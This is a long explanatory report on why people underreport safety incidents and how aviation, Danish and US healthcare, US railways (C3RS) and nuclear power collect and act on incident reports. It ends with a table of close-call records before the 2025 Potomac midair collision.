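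Competition discourages firms from reporting incidents when their rivals stay silent. Suppose two contractors each have six reportable injuries a year, and one reports all six while the other reports two. A client who compares the reports will think the honest firm is three times as dangerous. Neither firm would look worse than the other if both reported everything, but neither can be sure that the other will. An authority can reduce this problem by checking reports against hospital records or by keeping firms' individual counts from their clients, though withholding the counts also deprives clients of information about safety.

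Damage to a company's reputation can cost it more than any likely fine. Laube and Böhme cite research in which companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a security breach. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $21 million. The loss comes from the public announcement, so a confidential report to an authority should cost much less. But some European authorities can publish what they receive, and firms have to consider that risk when deciding whether to report.

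Because firms and their staff have different motives, a penalty on the firm may not change what its staff do. A large fine may persuade directors to want every incident reported, but a section manager who expects a reprimand for each report still has a reason to keep quiet. If reports must go from a worker to a supervisor to head office and then to the authority, and each of the first three passes on 80% of the incidents they know about, the authority hears about 51% of those the workers knew about (0.8³). The directors may believe that the company reports everything, because they see only the incidents that reach them.

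### Professional duty

Many professionals would say that they report incidents because it is part of their job, and that weighing the downsides of reporting against those of silence has little to do with it. There is good evidence for this. Voluntary schemes have no penalty for silence, so the model predicts that nobody will report to them if reporting has any downside, yet they do receive reports. Norms also seem to differ between professions. A survey in *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents* found that nurses were three times as likely as doctors to report events that caused no harm. Differences in liability or workload could explain part of that gap, but a penalty on the hospital could not, because it would be the same whether a nurse or a doctor stayed silent.

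The model can include duty as an extra term, D, for the value that a person places on reporting for its own sake:

c + L < p × F + D

For a near miss that left no evidence, the expected penalty for silence (p × F) is close to zero, so almost any report will depend on a sense of duty (D). Duty therefore matters most for near misses, but it can outweigh only a limited L. If a supervisor starts to punish people who report, L rises, and some of those who used to report out of duty will stop.

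A sense of duty doesn't always lead people to report, either. Of the 308 nurses in the survey about discipline, 142 (46%) agreed that it wasn't their responsibility to report somebody else's mistakes. Some railway maintenance teams saw reporting an injury as a sign of weakness, and workers helped injured colleagues to carry on.

Network Rail's workforce probably left hundreds of injuries unreported, even though RSSB found "a real passion for safety" in many of the directors, managers and frontline staff it interviewed. Some contractors and projects continued to report openly under the same pressure, so RSSB blamed the combination of numerical targets and the company's culture. It thought targets could work where managers treated a missed one as a chance to learn.

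## How aviation gets its reports

Pilots and airlines have many of the same reasons to stay silent as Network Rail's workers and contractors. A pilot who reports a mistake can lose their licence, an airline can lose customers, and a near miss leaves no wreckage to reveal it. Very few flights end in an accident, but Europe's central database still received 291,458 reports in 2019.

US law requires rather few aviation incident reports. Much of what US authorities know about near misses comes from people who report voluntarily in return for protection, and from radar and flight recorders, which pick up events whether or not anyone reports them. European law imposes a much broader duty to report, but it also protects the people who do.

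### What US law requires

After an accident, the aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. The current text of this rule, Part 830, is in eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*. An event is an accident if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if the aircraft is substantially damaged. The rule also lists 12 types of serious incident that operators must report immediately, such as an in-flight fire or a failure of the flight controls.

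Only two entries on the list deal with near-collisions. One covers alerts from the onboard system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It applies only if the aircraft receiving the alert was on an instrument flight plan and the crew had to obey the alert to avert a substantial risk of collision. The other applies to airline flights when something is on a runway where it shouldn't be and a crew or driver has to act immediately to avoid a collision.

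Part 830 defines an "incident" as anything short of an accident that affects or could affect safety, but operators must notify the NTSB only of the listed events. If two light aircraft without collision-avoidance systems pass within 50 feet of each other, neither operator has to tell the NTSB. Even after a listed incident, the operator files a written report only if the NTSB asks for one.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, separately invites pilots to report near midair collisions. Moore's *Aviation Safety* (1987), a report for Congress, explains that the FAA set no minimum distance and counted any encounter a pilot believed was a near miss. The FAA received 2,610 such reports in 1986–88. GAO's *Near Mid-Air Collisions* (1989) warned that these figures were a poor guide to overall safety, because the reports were subjective and nobody knew how many incidents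 had gone unreported.

### Europe's broader duty

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* requires individuals as well as organisations to report. Captains, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and the ground staff who fuel, load or tow aircraft must report events that may pose a significant risk to safety. These include near collisions, fuel problems and maintenance errors, so the duty covers many events in which nobody was hurt.

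A person has 72 hours after becoming aware of an event to report it, normally to their employer. The employer then has another 72 hours to tell the authority, so a report can take six days to get there. If the employer's analysis finds a safety risk, the employer must send preliminary results within 30 days of the original report and, in principle, final results within three months. Organisations and national authorities must also run voluntary reporting channels for anything the mandatory system might miss.

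The regulation combines this duty with a just culture. Employers may not penalise staff because of what a report contains, and authorities may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach of the rules if they know about it only from a report. The protection extends to other people named in the report but not to wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law can override the ban on proceedings. Anyone who deliberately fails to report an event they had a duty to report is meant to lose the protection. In the earlier model, the regulation reduces the loss from reporting (L) and raises the penalty for silence (F).

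Reports have increased since the regulation began to apply in 2015. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) puts that year's total at just over 200,000, so the 2019 figure was about 45% higher. But air traffic also grew, and most countries store mandatory and voluntary reports together, so the Commission couldn't tell how far people and organisations were complying with the duty to report.

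The protection was also incomplete in practice. Eleven member states had failed to name a body to enforce the just-culture rules, and in small organisations colleagues could still work out who had filed a report. The accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect, but the Commission could not separate the regulation's effect from that of other safety measures.

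### How a report passes through ASRS

*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces ASRS, NASA's voluntary system, to a programme the FAA launched in 1975. A few months earlier, an airliner had hit a mountain in Virginia and killed 92 people. The FAA ran the programme itself, and most aviation organisations opposed it because they didn't trust the agency. In 1976 the FAA brought in NASA as an "honest broker" to receive the reports.

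Gabriel Accascina, a pilot, describes filing a report in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Accascina was flying near a busy airport in California when another radio call blocked part of a controller's message. The lost words would have distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". Accascina took the message as permission to enter the controlled airspace and briefly flew through a corner of it. No harm resulted, and Part 830 does not cover such an event, but the same misunderstanding could put an aircraft in the path of an airliner.

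Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can report to ASRS. NASA staff first check whether a report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they send it, with the reporter's name, to the Justice Department or the NTSB, and send a copy to the FAA. Eisenbraun writes that no other report leaves NASA with a name on it.

An analyst then reads the report and may phone the reporter for more detail. Around 1980, about 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached the reporter in roughly 70% of those cases. Next, the analyst detaches the strip of the form with the reporter's name, returns it as proof of filing, and removes any other identifying details. NASA aimed to do this within 72 hours and destroyed the original form after 45 days.

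The reporter gets two kinds of protection. The FAA can't use the report as evidence unless it involves a crime or an accident. And if the FAA learns of the event another way, such as from radar, it may still record a violation but waives the fine or the suspension of the pilot's licence. Dyer, in *Aviation Safety and Reporting System ASRS in Jeopardy*, lists the conditions: the person must file within 10 days, the act must be neither deliberate nor criminal, and the waiver is available only once every five years.

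The waiver is valuable only to people who might get caught. Suppose a pilot expects a suspension to cost $20,000 in lost pay and a report to take $100 worth of time to write. If NASA keeps the report confidential, filing is in the pilot's own interest when the chance that the FAA finds out exceeds 0.5% (100 / 20,000). That chance might be close to zero without radar or witnesses, and there would be nothing to waive if the FAA didn't penalize mistakes. So the incentive to report voluntarily partly depends on the FAA's ability to detect and punish them.

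This probably skews the reports ASRS receives. A pilot has more reason to report flying at the wrong altitude, which a controller can see, than falling asleep for a minute in the cockpit. Langhorne Bond, who led the FAA in the late 1970s, complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond considered this an abuse, but a safety researcher would want pilots to behave this way.

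Some of these reports led to changes without an accident happening first. On a moonless night, a pilot approaching Las Vegas descended to 3,500 feet with a controller's permission, then learned that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. This was the second report of such an incident, so NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures.

### Airline schemes and flight recorders

ASRS is one of many voluntary channels. Wei and Heim count at least eight FAA programmes for different groups of aviation workers, including dispatchers, flight attendants and technicians. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), an airline's employees report to a committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union. If the committee accepts a report, it agrees on a remedy such as extra training, and the FAA doesn't seek a fine or suspension. Crimes and deliberate violations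 don't qualify.

An ASAP committee can act faster than NASA because it knows the airline's routes and procedures and can question the crew. But the employer sits on the committee, so reporting to it requires more trust from employees than reporting to NASA. A pilot can also report the same event to ASRS.

The FAA created a similar scheme for controllers, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP). Rosenkrans (2012) reports that it generated far more voluntary reports than controllers had filed in the past. ASRS officials, who began processing copies in November 2009, also thought the reports had become more candid and detailed. The NTSB had been worried about controllers not reporting their errors since at least 1983, when it urged the FAA to require complete reporting of those errors and to replace its punitive approach, possibly with an immunity programme.

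Airlines also learn of events that nobody reports. Many routinely copy flight recorder data after ordinary flights, and software flags any flight that exceeded a set limit, for example by approaching too fast or landing too hard. US airlines do this voluntarily, and the FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish anyone, except for crimes and deliberate acts.

But recorder data covers only what the sensors measure and rarely shows why something happened. In Accascina's case, radar could have shown an aircraft in the wrong airspace, but only the pilot could explain what the message had seemed to mean. Recorders and voluntary reports are more useful together than either is alone.

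### Does immunity bring in more reports?

The FAA tried immunity before ASRS existed. It had encouraged pilots to report near midair collisions since 1959. According to an FAA notice, under one early scheme the agency could still discipline a pilot if it had other evidence. The Civil Aeronautics Board, another federal agency, ended that scheme after about three years because it thought further reports would only repeat what it already knew.

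The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) announced a stronger promise. From 1 January 1968, the agency would take no action against anyone involved in a reported near midair collision, even if the report revealed a violation. The FAA made this promise because many incidents had gone unreported when people feared enforcement, according to its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969). The agency had planned a one-year study but extended the promise until the end of 1971.

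Eisenbraun writes that reports "fell dramatically" after immunity ended, and that the FAA then abandoned the scheme because so few were coming in. This is weak evidence that immunity encourages reporting. Eisenbraun gives no numbers and relies on testimony to Congress by supporters of immunity. The article also implies that immunity lasted about a year, but FAA documents show it lasted four. And the FAA didn't stop collecting reports, since its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) still urged pilots to send them.

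The FAA also said it ended immunity because data from later years had confirmed the 1968 findings, so the policy was no longer needed (official FAA chronology, quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson*, 2007). This reasoning makes sense if near-miss reports are a research sample, but not if the aim is to hear about new dangers as they appear.

Even precise counts would not have isolated the effect of immunity. While immunity lasted, pilots could report on a printed form that needed no stamp. The FAA cancelled the form on the day immunity ended and asked pilots to contact one of its offices instead, for example by radio or telephone, so reporting became less convenient as well as riskier. At the start of the study, a national campaign for reports might have attracted more of them even without immunity.

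The FAA offered to waive penalties in 1975, but few reports came in. After NASA began receiving the reports in 1976, the number rose about tenfold, according to testimony that Eisenbraun cites. The waiver was in place before and after this change, so it can't explain the rise by itself. NASA's independence is a likely reason, but aviation organisations also began recommending the reporting scheme then, after the FAA agreed to keep airline names and aircraft models out of the database.

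In 1979, Bond proposed ending immunity but keeping reporters' names confidential. The FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and Bond said that immunity had blocked another 116. John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee that oversaw ASRS, replied that the FAA had lost about 28% of the blocked cases by failing to ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report. Burton blamed another 40% on the FAA's equipment or procedures.

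By one estimate, only about 3% of reports to ASRS concerned matters that the FAA was trying to enforce. But pilots may have filed many of the others for immunity too, as a precaution, because pilots who make a mistake don't know whether the FAA has noticed.

The two sides compromised. The original waiver protected everyone involved in an event if anyone reported it. The new one protected only the person who filed, and only if they had no earlier violation on record since the programme began. Critics feared that people would stop reporting. ASRS still runs almost half a century later, and the New York Times, quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls*, found that the number of near misses in the ASRS database had more than doubled in a decade. The programme evidently did not need blanket immunity, though nobody knows how many more reports such immunity would have brought in.

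### When the count changes and the danger may not

A rise in the number of reports can mean more danger, better reporting or both. The number can also depend on what the recipient does with the reports. After the FAA dismissed three-quarters of its controllers during a strike in 1981, it often cited a falling number of near midair collisions as evidence that flying was as safe as before. According to Moore, a consumer group obtained the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found that many had never entered the database.

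The FAA had counted pilots' reports only after its inspectors investigated them. The inspectors never investigated some reports, and others never reached headquarters. The FAA later raised its total for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its total for 1984 from 299 to 589, so it had originally left out 40% of the reports for 1983 and 49% of those for 1984. The correction also raised the increase between the two years from 5% to 24%.

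A similar question arose around 2010, when the FAA encouraged controllers to report their own errors without fear of punishment. Reported errors rose by more than half in a year, according to Flying, which said the new policy could explain much of the increase. One way to check whether errors had actually increased is to look where computers were already recording them, because the policy couldn't affect those counts. Jansen (2013) reports that the transport department's inspector general took a 39% increase in one group of errors as a sign that some of the overall rise was real.

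The FAA relied on controllers and pilots to report when aircraft came closer together than the rules allow, until it introduced a system that recorded these events automatically (Bellamy, 2013). The annual count then rose from 1,895 to 4,394. If the true number of events was the same in both years, the old system found 43% as many as the new one. If the true number rose by a third, the old system found about 58% as many as the new one would have found in the same year.

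The FAA attributed the increase to better reporting. It also noted that high-risk events had become a smaller share of the total, according to AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses*. That would be expected if the old system had mostly missed minor events, but the number of high-risk events could still have risen. Only some facilities had automatic recording, and controllers were also reporting under the no-punishment policy. The figures support the claim that the two changes together uncovered many events, but they can't show how much each contributed.

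A better test would introduce the changes at different times in different places. If automatic recording began at half of the facilities and reports rose only there, the computers would be the likely cause. Unlike a national total, a comparison of voluntary reports with the computer's list at the same facility would also show which events people had left out.

### Bird strikes

The aviation scheme that captures the largest share of incidents is voluntary. Wildlife biologist Richard Dolbeer estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems, according to Wei and Heim. That is well above the rates for injuries and ship accidents that had to be reported by law.

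A bird strike is unusually easy to report. It often leaves a dent, blood or a dead bird, the pilot is rarely at fault, and several people may know about it. Most of the reports in the bird strike database came through one central system, but at least 10 other systems contributed. Staff of the FAA's air traffic organisation supplied 7% of all the reports and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources.

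Several possible reporters can make up for a modest reporting rate. If a pilot, a mechanic, a controller and an airport worker all know about a bird strike, and each has an independent 45% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 91% (1 − 0.55⁴). But Dolbeer's estimate covers only birds that hit an aircraft, not those that passed just in front of an engine.

### Why these methods work in aviation

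A crew that makes a mistake in the air often has witnesses. Controllers watch radar screens, other pilots listen on the same radio frequency, and onboard equipment records the flight. One reason Bond gave for thinking ASRS could survive without immunity was that an observer or third party had reported six out of ten incidents involving human error. A hospital ward usually has no equivalent of radar, and a nurse who catches a medication error alone can be fairly sure nobody else will find out.

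Pilots and controllers also need a licence to work. The FAA can suspend that licence, so a promise from the FAA not to suspend it matters a lot to them. The railway workers who feared worse shifts or redundancy would have gained little from a similar promise by the rail regulator, because their managers controlled those consequences.

In the United States, the FAA makes the rules, the NTSB investigates accidents and NASA collects confidential reports. The NTSB can criticise the FAA as well as airlines, and NASA doesn't bring enforcement cases. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) notes that international rules also require each country to have an independent accident investigator. This requirement doesn't guarantee a published final report. Of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023 that an airline industry task force classified, only 57% led to one.

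Airlines share an interest in preventing crashes, because one airline's crash can frighten other airlines' passengers, and the cause may be present in other fleets. They still have reason to hide their own problems if customers or regulators will compare their reports. European law therefore says that exchanging reports should not serve to rank companies on safety, and ASRS removed airline names from its data. Network Rail did the opposite with its league table. ASRS also removed aircraft models at the organisations' request, but this makes it harder to notice a fault that affects only one model.

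Aviation had most of these advantages at once, so its history can't show which matters most. They also help more with getting reports than with acting on them, as the unheeded warnings before the Potomac collision showed.

### Pilots who stay silent

Aviation incidents also go unreported, even where the law requires reports and protects the people who make them. Kolomiiets summarises interviews by Kioulepoglou and colleagues with pilots operating in Greece, where the EU regulation applies. Fear of blame, stigma and damage to their careers discouraged the pilots from reporting incidents. Nurses and railway workers gave much the same reasons. The interviews don't measure how many reports are missing, but they show that legal protection may not be enough to convince people that reporting is safe.

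Another study that Kolomiiets cites, by Gao and colleagues, followed accidents and voluntary reports in US commercial aviation over time. Past accidents and past reports together predicted the number of later reports better than past reports alone. Statisticians call this Granger causality, but it doesn't prove that accidents caused people to report. An accident could prompt people to report things they would previously have ignored, or a growing danger could cause first an accident and then more near misses to report.

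If accidents do prompt people to report, some near misses go unreported in quiet periods, when a warning would be most useful. A low number of reports after several years without a crash could mean either that flying has become safer or that pilots have stopped reporting close calls.

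## Results when other industries copied aviation

Hospitals and railways have copied only some of aviation's protections, so their results are a rough test of which ones matter. The number of reports often increased. Evidence that safety improved is much rarer, and the best of it comes from a single site on an American freight railway.

### Denmark's patient safety law

In 2001 a review of 1,097 patient records found that 9% of patients admitted to Danish hospitals had suffered an adverse event. Lundgaard, Raboel and colleagues (2005), in *The Danish patient safety experience*, describe how this finding led to a law that parliament passed unanimously in 2003. They worked for the Danish Society for Patient Safety, which had campaigned for the law.

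Since January 2004, hospital staff have had to report adverse events and near misses. The regions, which own the hospitals, must analyse the reports and act on them, and the law made the National Board of Health responsible for spreading the lessons. In return, nobody may discipline staff for what they report. The bodies that handle complaints, professional supervision and patient insurance can't see the reports, though they can still act if a patient complains about the same event. ASRS works much the same way.

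Denmark left out the neutral recipient. A report goes first to the hospital and region where the reporter works, and only an anonymised version goes to the national body. Staff may report anonymously, but most gave their names, which Lundgaard and colleagues took as a sign of trust.

The national board expected about 3,000 reports in the first year and received 5,740. Some led to local changes. In Copenhagen, staff reported 12 operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, five of which they had caught before the first cut, and the hospitals introduced a checking procedure for surgery. They also limited each department to one type of infusion pump. The national board produced much less, mainly newsletters and a handful of alerts. Lundgaard and colleagues considered this the system's greatest weakness, because the law didn't specify what the board had to deliver.

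Most incidents still went unreported. *Learning and feedback Danish patient safety incident reporting system can be improved* cites a study in which only 4% of incidents reached the national database. WHO cites a higher range, 7–15%, for healthcare reporting systems, but the studies may have counted different kinds of incident.

Jensen, Christensen and colleagues (2010) reviewed the literature and interviewed key people for *Patient safety in a health technology assessment perspective*. They found no evidence that the law had made patients safer, despite the substantial resources spent on the reporting system. This doesn't prove the law failed, because it took effect in every hospital at once, which left none for comparison. Repeating the 2001 record review would at least have shown whether harm had become less common.

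The number of incident reports from Danish hospitals fell from 51,039 in 2013 to 42,797 in 2016, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Patient safety incidents in Danish hospitals seriously under-reported* (2017). A representative of the patient safety organisation said nobody could tell whether the fall was random or incidents had really become rarer.

By then, the law's original supporters wanted to change it. The Danish Society for Patient Safety's *Optimisation of the Danish incident reporting system* (2016) called the system too bureaucratic and mentioned a care centre where staff spent 20 minutes registering that someone had dropped a tablet on the floor. Denmark's national audit agency had found that the official responsible for the national reports had to review them by hand and could cover only a limited share. The society proposed that staff report only serious or instructive incidents,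 which would cut the number of reports by about 80% in hospitals and 90% in municipal services.

Denmark narrowed its reporting duty in July 2023. Healthcare staff must now report events that had, or could have had, serious or fatal consequences, according to sundhed.dk's *Lovgrundlag for utilsigtede hændelser*. They no longer have to report minor events such as a tablet dropped on the floor, but they must still report the near misses most likely to share causes with severe accidents.

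A year later, in autumn 2024, the government wanted to close the database as part of a plan to cut 1,000 state jobs, according to the Danish Society for Patient Safety's *Årsberetning 2024* (2025). The law that protects reporters was also at risk, and many departments at Odense University Hospital argued for keeping both, according to the hospital's *Årsrapport for patientsikkerhed 2024*. Both survived, but the regions, which own the hospitals, took over the database and now run the national system as well as the local ones.

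### Protected reports in US hospitals

The US Patient Safety Act of 2005 copied a different part of aviation's approach, voluntary reports that are hard to use against the person who made them. Hospitals may send accounts of what went wrong to patient safety organisations, which analyse them. Material a hospital prepares for this purpose is privileged, so an injured patient's lawyer generally can't obtain it or use it in court. The Act doesn't require reporting, and it doesn't create a single national recipient like NASA.

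The federal audit of harm in hospitals gives an indirect idea of how much hospitals were sharing voluntarily 13 years after Congress passed the Act. The hospitals had captured 94 harm events, and no rule required them to report 79 of these. HHS OIG found that they voluntarily reported seven of those 79 (9%) to an outside body for learning purposes. With so few events, the true rate could be between about 4% and 17%. The auditors weren't evaluating the Act, and hospitals might have shared even less without it.

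Legal privilege limits what lawyers may see, so it mainly protects against lawsuits. Lawsuits were a minor theme in the research on why hospital staff stay silent, and privilege does little for a nurse who worries about a manager's reaction. Hospitals have more to fear from lawsuits than nurses do, but they can also avoid that risk by not submitting reports, which takes less work.

NASA also ran a voluntary, confidential reporting system for US veterans' hospitals, modelled on ASRS. It came closest to copying aviation's use of a neutral body to receive reports, but it couldn't offer the licence waiver that pilots get, because states license doctors and nurses. The hospitals also had their own reporting system, so staff who trusted it had little reason to report to NASA.

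Most Danish regions adopted the internal programme's method for deciding which reports to investigate first, according to Lundgaard and colleagues. Staff score each event by how severe it was and how often something similar is likely to happen. They treat potential harm as seriously as actual harm, so a near miss that could have killed someone gets the same severity score as a death.

### Close calls on US railways

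The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, had noticed by 2002 that accidents caused by human error had hardly declined in a decade. Its records showed what had happened but seldom why. Railway workers had good reason not to explain. Managers tended to discipline workers who broke rules, and under a 1908 law an injured worker's compensation depends on how much of the blame falls on the employer, so each side gains financially by blaming the other.

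The FRA responded with the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which borrowed heavily from ASRS. Workers report voluntarily to an outside body, which removes their names. At first this was the government's transport statistics bureau at some sites, and later it was NASA. The employer agrees not to discipline workers for events the programme covers, and the FRA agrees not to penalise the railway. Unlike ASRS, C3RS also has a local team of workers, managers and FRA inspectors that analyses the reports and recommends fixes to senior managers.

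*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed four pilot sites for five years each, two at freight railways and two at passenger railways. Its results identify the sites only by number.

At Site 1, derailments caused by human error fell by 41% after the first fixes, from 4.85 to 2.87 per 100,000 cars moved. At a comparison site on the same railway, the rate rose from 2.15 to 2.35, a change small enough to be due to chance. The fixes included a camera in the yard and reflective markers that made it easier to see how a switch was set.

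This is the strongest result from any of these programmes, but it has weaknesses. Site 1 started with more than twice the comparison site's derailment rate, so it had more problems to fix and may have received other attention. It also had another safety programme. The 53% fall in its accident costs is less convincing, because the evaluators left out a month with a derailment that cost over $2 million, and even then the difference could be due to chance.

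Site 2 shows how a promise not to punish can prevent an accident directly. If a train runs through a switch set for the other track, it damages the switch, and the next train may derail. Crews had sometimes tried to repair the damage themselves without telling anyone, and not always properly. Once C3RS protected them from discipline, they told their managers, who could have the switch repaired at once without waiting for an analyst to find a pattern.

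There were 30% fewer derailments caused by damaged switches in months when workers reported at least one damaged switch to C3RS than in other months, including those in the years before the programme. The evaluators accounted for snowfall, but they decided to group the months this way after interviewing people at the site. At Site 3, yard derailments fell by 20%, which was not statistically significant. Neither result includes figures from a comparison site.

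Derailments caused by human error also fell at Site 4, by 41%, but they fell by 39% in the parts of the railway outside the programme, so the drop is weak evidence that C3RS worked. Without similar figures for Sites 2 and 3, we can't credit C3RS with all of their smaller improvements.

Site 4 also received more than three times as many reports per worker as any other site, but with no measurable effect on safety. Ranney and colleagues thought some workers there reported mainly to avoid discipline and gave few details. Workers didn't help managers carry out the fixes, either. A regulator who judged the four sites by their number of reports would have chosen the wrong one as a model.

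Success didn't keep every site in the programme. Both freight sites withdrew, while the two passenger railways stayed. Site 1 worried that NASA's national database would reveal its identity. Site 4 wanted every member of a crew to report before any of them could be protected, and the national union refused.

A second evaluation, *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024), found weaker evidence of benefit. Participating railways sometimes had lower accident rates than others, but not consistently, and the comparison didn't account for other differences between them. Only one railway in the study formally tracked its reports, the fixes that followed and their effects. When the Federal Railroad Administration announced in 2024 that Norfolk Southern would join a pilot, it overstated the evidence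 by saying that the reporting system (C3RS) had been proved to improve rail safety.

In March 2023, after a Norfolk Southern train derailed in Ohio, the largest freight railways promised to join C3RS, but they disagreed with the unions about which of aviation's rules to copy. According to Fortune (2024), the railways' trade group wanted to be able to discipline workers who reported the same violation more than once in five years, and said aviation does the same. Unions replied that workers already avoided the companies' own safety hotlines because they feared retribution.

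Workers' distrust persisted in a later pilot at three terminals of one large freight railway. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) found that workers doubted the promises of confidentiality and protection, and their reports often lacked detail. The railway had planned the pilot for only 12 months, the same length as earlier safety initiatives it had dropped. The evaluation collected most of its information in the first nine months and didn't measure accidents, so it can't show whether trust would have grown or safety improved.

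### Two channels in nuclear power

Nuclear power in the United States has both a strict regulator and a confidential industry channel. Plant operators must report listed events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, publishes the reports and can fine an operator or order a plant to shut down. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It shares reports of operating problems among its members and sends experienced staff to assess each plant, but it keeps those assessments from the public.

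Operators have a strong reason to be candid with INPO, because a severe accident at one plant could turn the public against all operators. The NRC has its own inspectors at the plants, so it doesn't have to rely on the operators' candour.

The industry also has few plants, and they resemble each other more than hospital wards do, so a lesson from one often applies to another. International reporting also groups similar events. Wei and Heim note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors.

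This arrangement shows that mandatory public reports and confidential sharing can coexist. We can't tell from it how much INPO contributes to safety, because the NRC also tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island, and no group of US plants had only one of the two bodies to serve as a comparison.

### Why the results differed

All four railway sites protected workers from punishment for reporting and sent their reports to an outside recipient, so neither feature can explain why the results differed. The sites where safety improved had workers who helped carry out fixes, managers who supported the programme and a constructive way to settle disputes. These features were less common at the other sites, but with only four sites, the evaluation can't show which of them was essential.

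Protection still seems to encourage reporting, provided it covers the penalty the reporter fears. C3RS binds both the regulator and the railway, which can suspend or dismiss a worker. The Danish law also protects staff from discipline, whereas privilege under the US Patient Safety Act mostly protects against lawsuits. This could be one reason Danish staff sent more reports than expected while US hospitals volunteered so few, though Denmark also made reporting compulsory.

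Railways also find it easier to tell whether a programme works. A derailment blocks a track and costs money, so managers usually know about it even if nobody reports it to C3RS. The evaluators could count derailments separately from close calls and see whether derailments fell. Danish officials had no separate count of patient harm to compare with the 42,797 reports in 2016, so fewer reports could mean less harm or less reporting.

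Each report takes more work to handle when a system covers a wider range of events. Damaged switches have a familiar cause and an obvious repair, so a local team can act on one report. A national healthcare system receives reports about drugs, surgery, pumps and suicides, which each need different expertise. Denmark added to this work when it extended mandatory reporting to all types of adverse event in hospitals in 2006 and to pharmacies, general practices and municipal care in 2010.

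Someone also has to pay for the analysis. The FRA funds NASA's work on C3RS, and NASA staff can call the people who file reports to fill in gaps. Denmark made reporting a legal duty, which could produce hundreds of thousands of reports, without ensuring that the national body could read them all. But central funding isn't enough. C3RS teams did much of the analysis in whatever time their employers allowed, and many lacked the authority or money to make the changes they recommended.

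### Confidentiality and the public's right to know

The main objection to these protections is that they can hide failures from the people who were harmed. A Danish patient can complain about an error only after learning of it, and the complaints body can't search the reporting system for it. The US privilege can let a hospital withhold its own analysis from a patient who is suing it. The public also can't use confidential reports to avoid a dangerous hospital or railway.

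Supporters reply that an authority can protect the reporter and still publish the lesson. NASA does this for C3RS. It puts reports without names in a public database, issues a quarterly newsletter and sends alerts about urgent hazards such as a faulty gate at a level crossing, according to Multer and colleagues. The Danish Society for Patient Safety recommended studying how other countries publish anonymised incidents. Its working group included organisations for disabled people as well as doctors, nurses and hospital owners.

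This is a good answer for a patient who wants hospitals to stop repeating a mistake, but it doesn't help one who wants to know what happened in their own operation. The second patient needs a separate right to an explanation, and evidence that doesn't depend on the confidential report. Under the US Act, the original medical record doesn't become privileged when a hospital sends an analysis to a patient safety organisation.

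Publishing lessons also has limits. At a small railway, removing names may not hide who was involved, because colleagues can recognise an event from its details. Site 1 left C3RS over fears of being identified in the national database, even though the programme seemed to be working there. Lessons can also fail to spread for reasons other than confidentiality. In the recent freight pilot, one terminal corrected some outdated terminology, and its team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem but didn't recommend correcting it there.

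The case for confidentiality is strongest for near misses. If a nurse working alone catches a wrong dose, the public loses little when the report is confidential, because the nurse might not report it otherwise. The case is much weaker when a patient has died or been permanently injured, since there are usually records and witnesses, and the family has a direct interest in knowing what happened. A legislature can require hospitals to explain deaths to families and still keep reports of near misses confidential.

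## What happens after a report is filed

After a report is filed, someone has to pick it out from the others (triage), find out why the event happened, look for the same cause in other reports, warn the people who can remove that cause, and check that they have done so.

Investigating a report takes far more staff time than reading it. If reading takes five minutes, an investigation takes 50 hours, and a full-time employee works 1,700 hours a year, a system that receives 3 million reports a year would need about 150 people to read them all and nearly 90,000 to investigate them all. The steps after an investigation take less staff time but can burden other people more, because acting on a warning may mean closing a route, replacing equipment or overruling a manager.

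### Close calls before the Potomac collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board died. The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a charted path down the river, and the jet was about to land on runway 33, whose approach crosses that path. A helicopter over the east bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

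Several organisations already had records of close calls between helicopters and other aircraft near the airport. The following figures come from the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). ASIAS is a programme in which the FAA, airlines and others pool safety data.

| Record | Period | Helicopter close calls near the airport | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports to airlines | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 of 16,116 reports | Airlines, ASIAS |
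| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 of 520 reports | FAA, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 of 172,518 reports | FAA, ASIAS |
| ASRS | 1988–2024 | 33 reports | Anyone |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 of 24 reports | Army |
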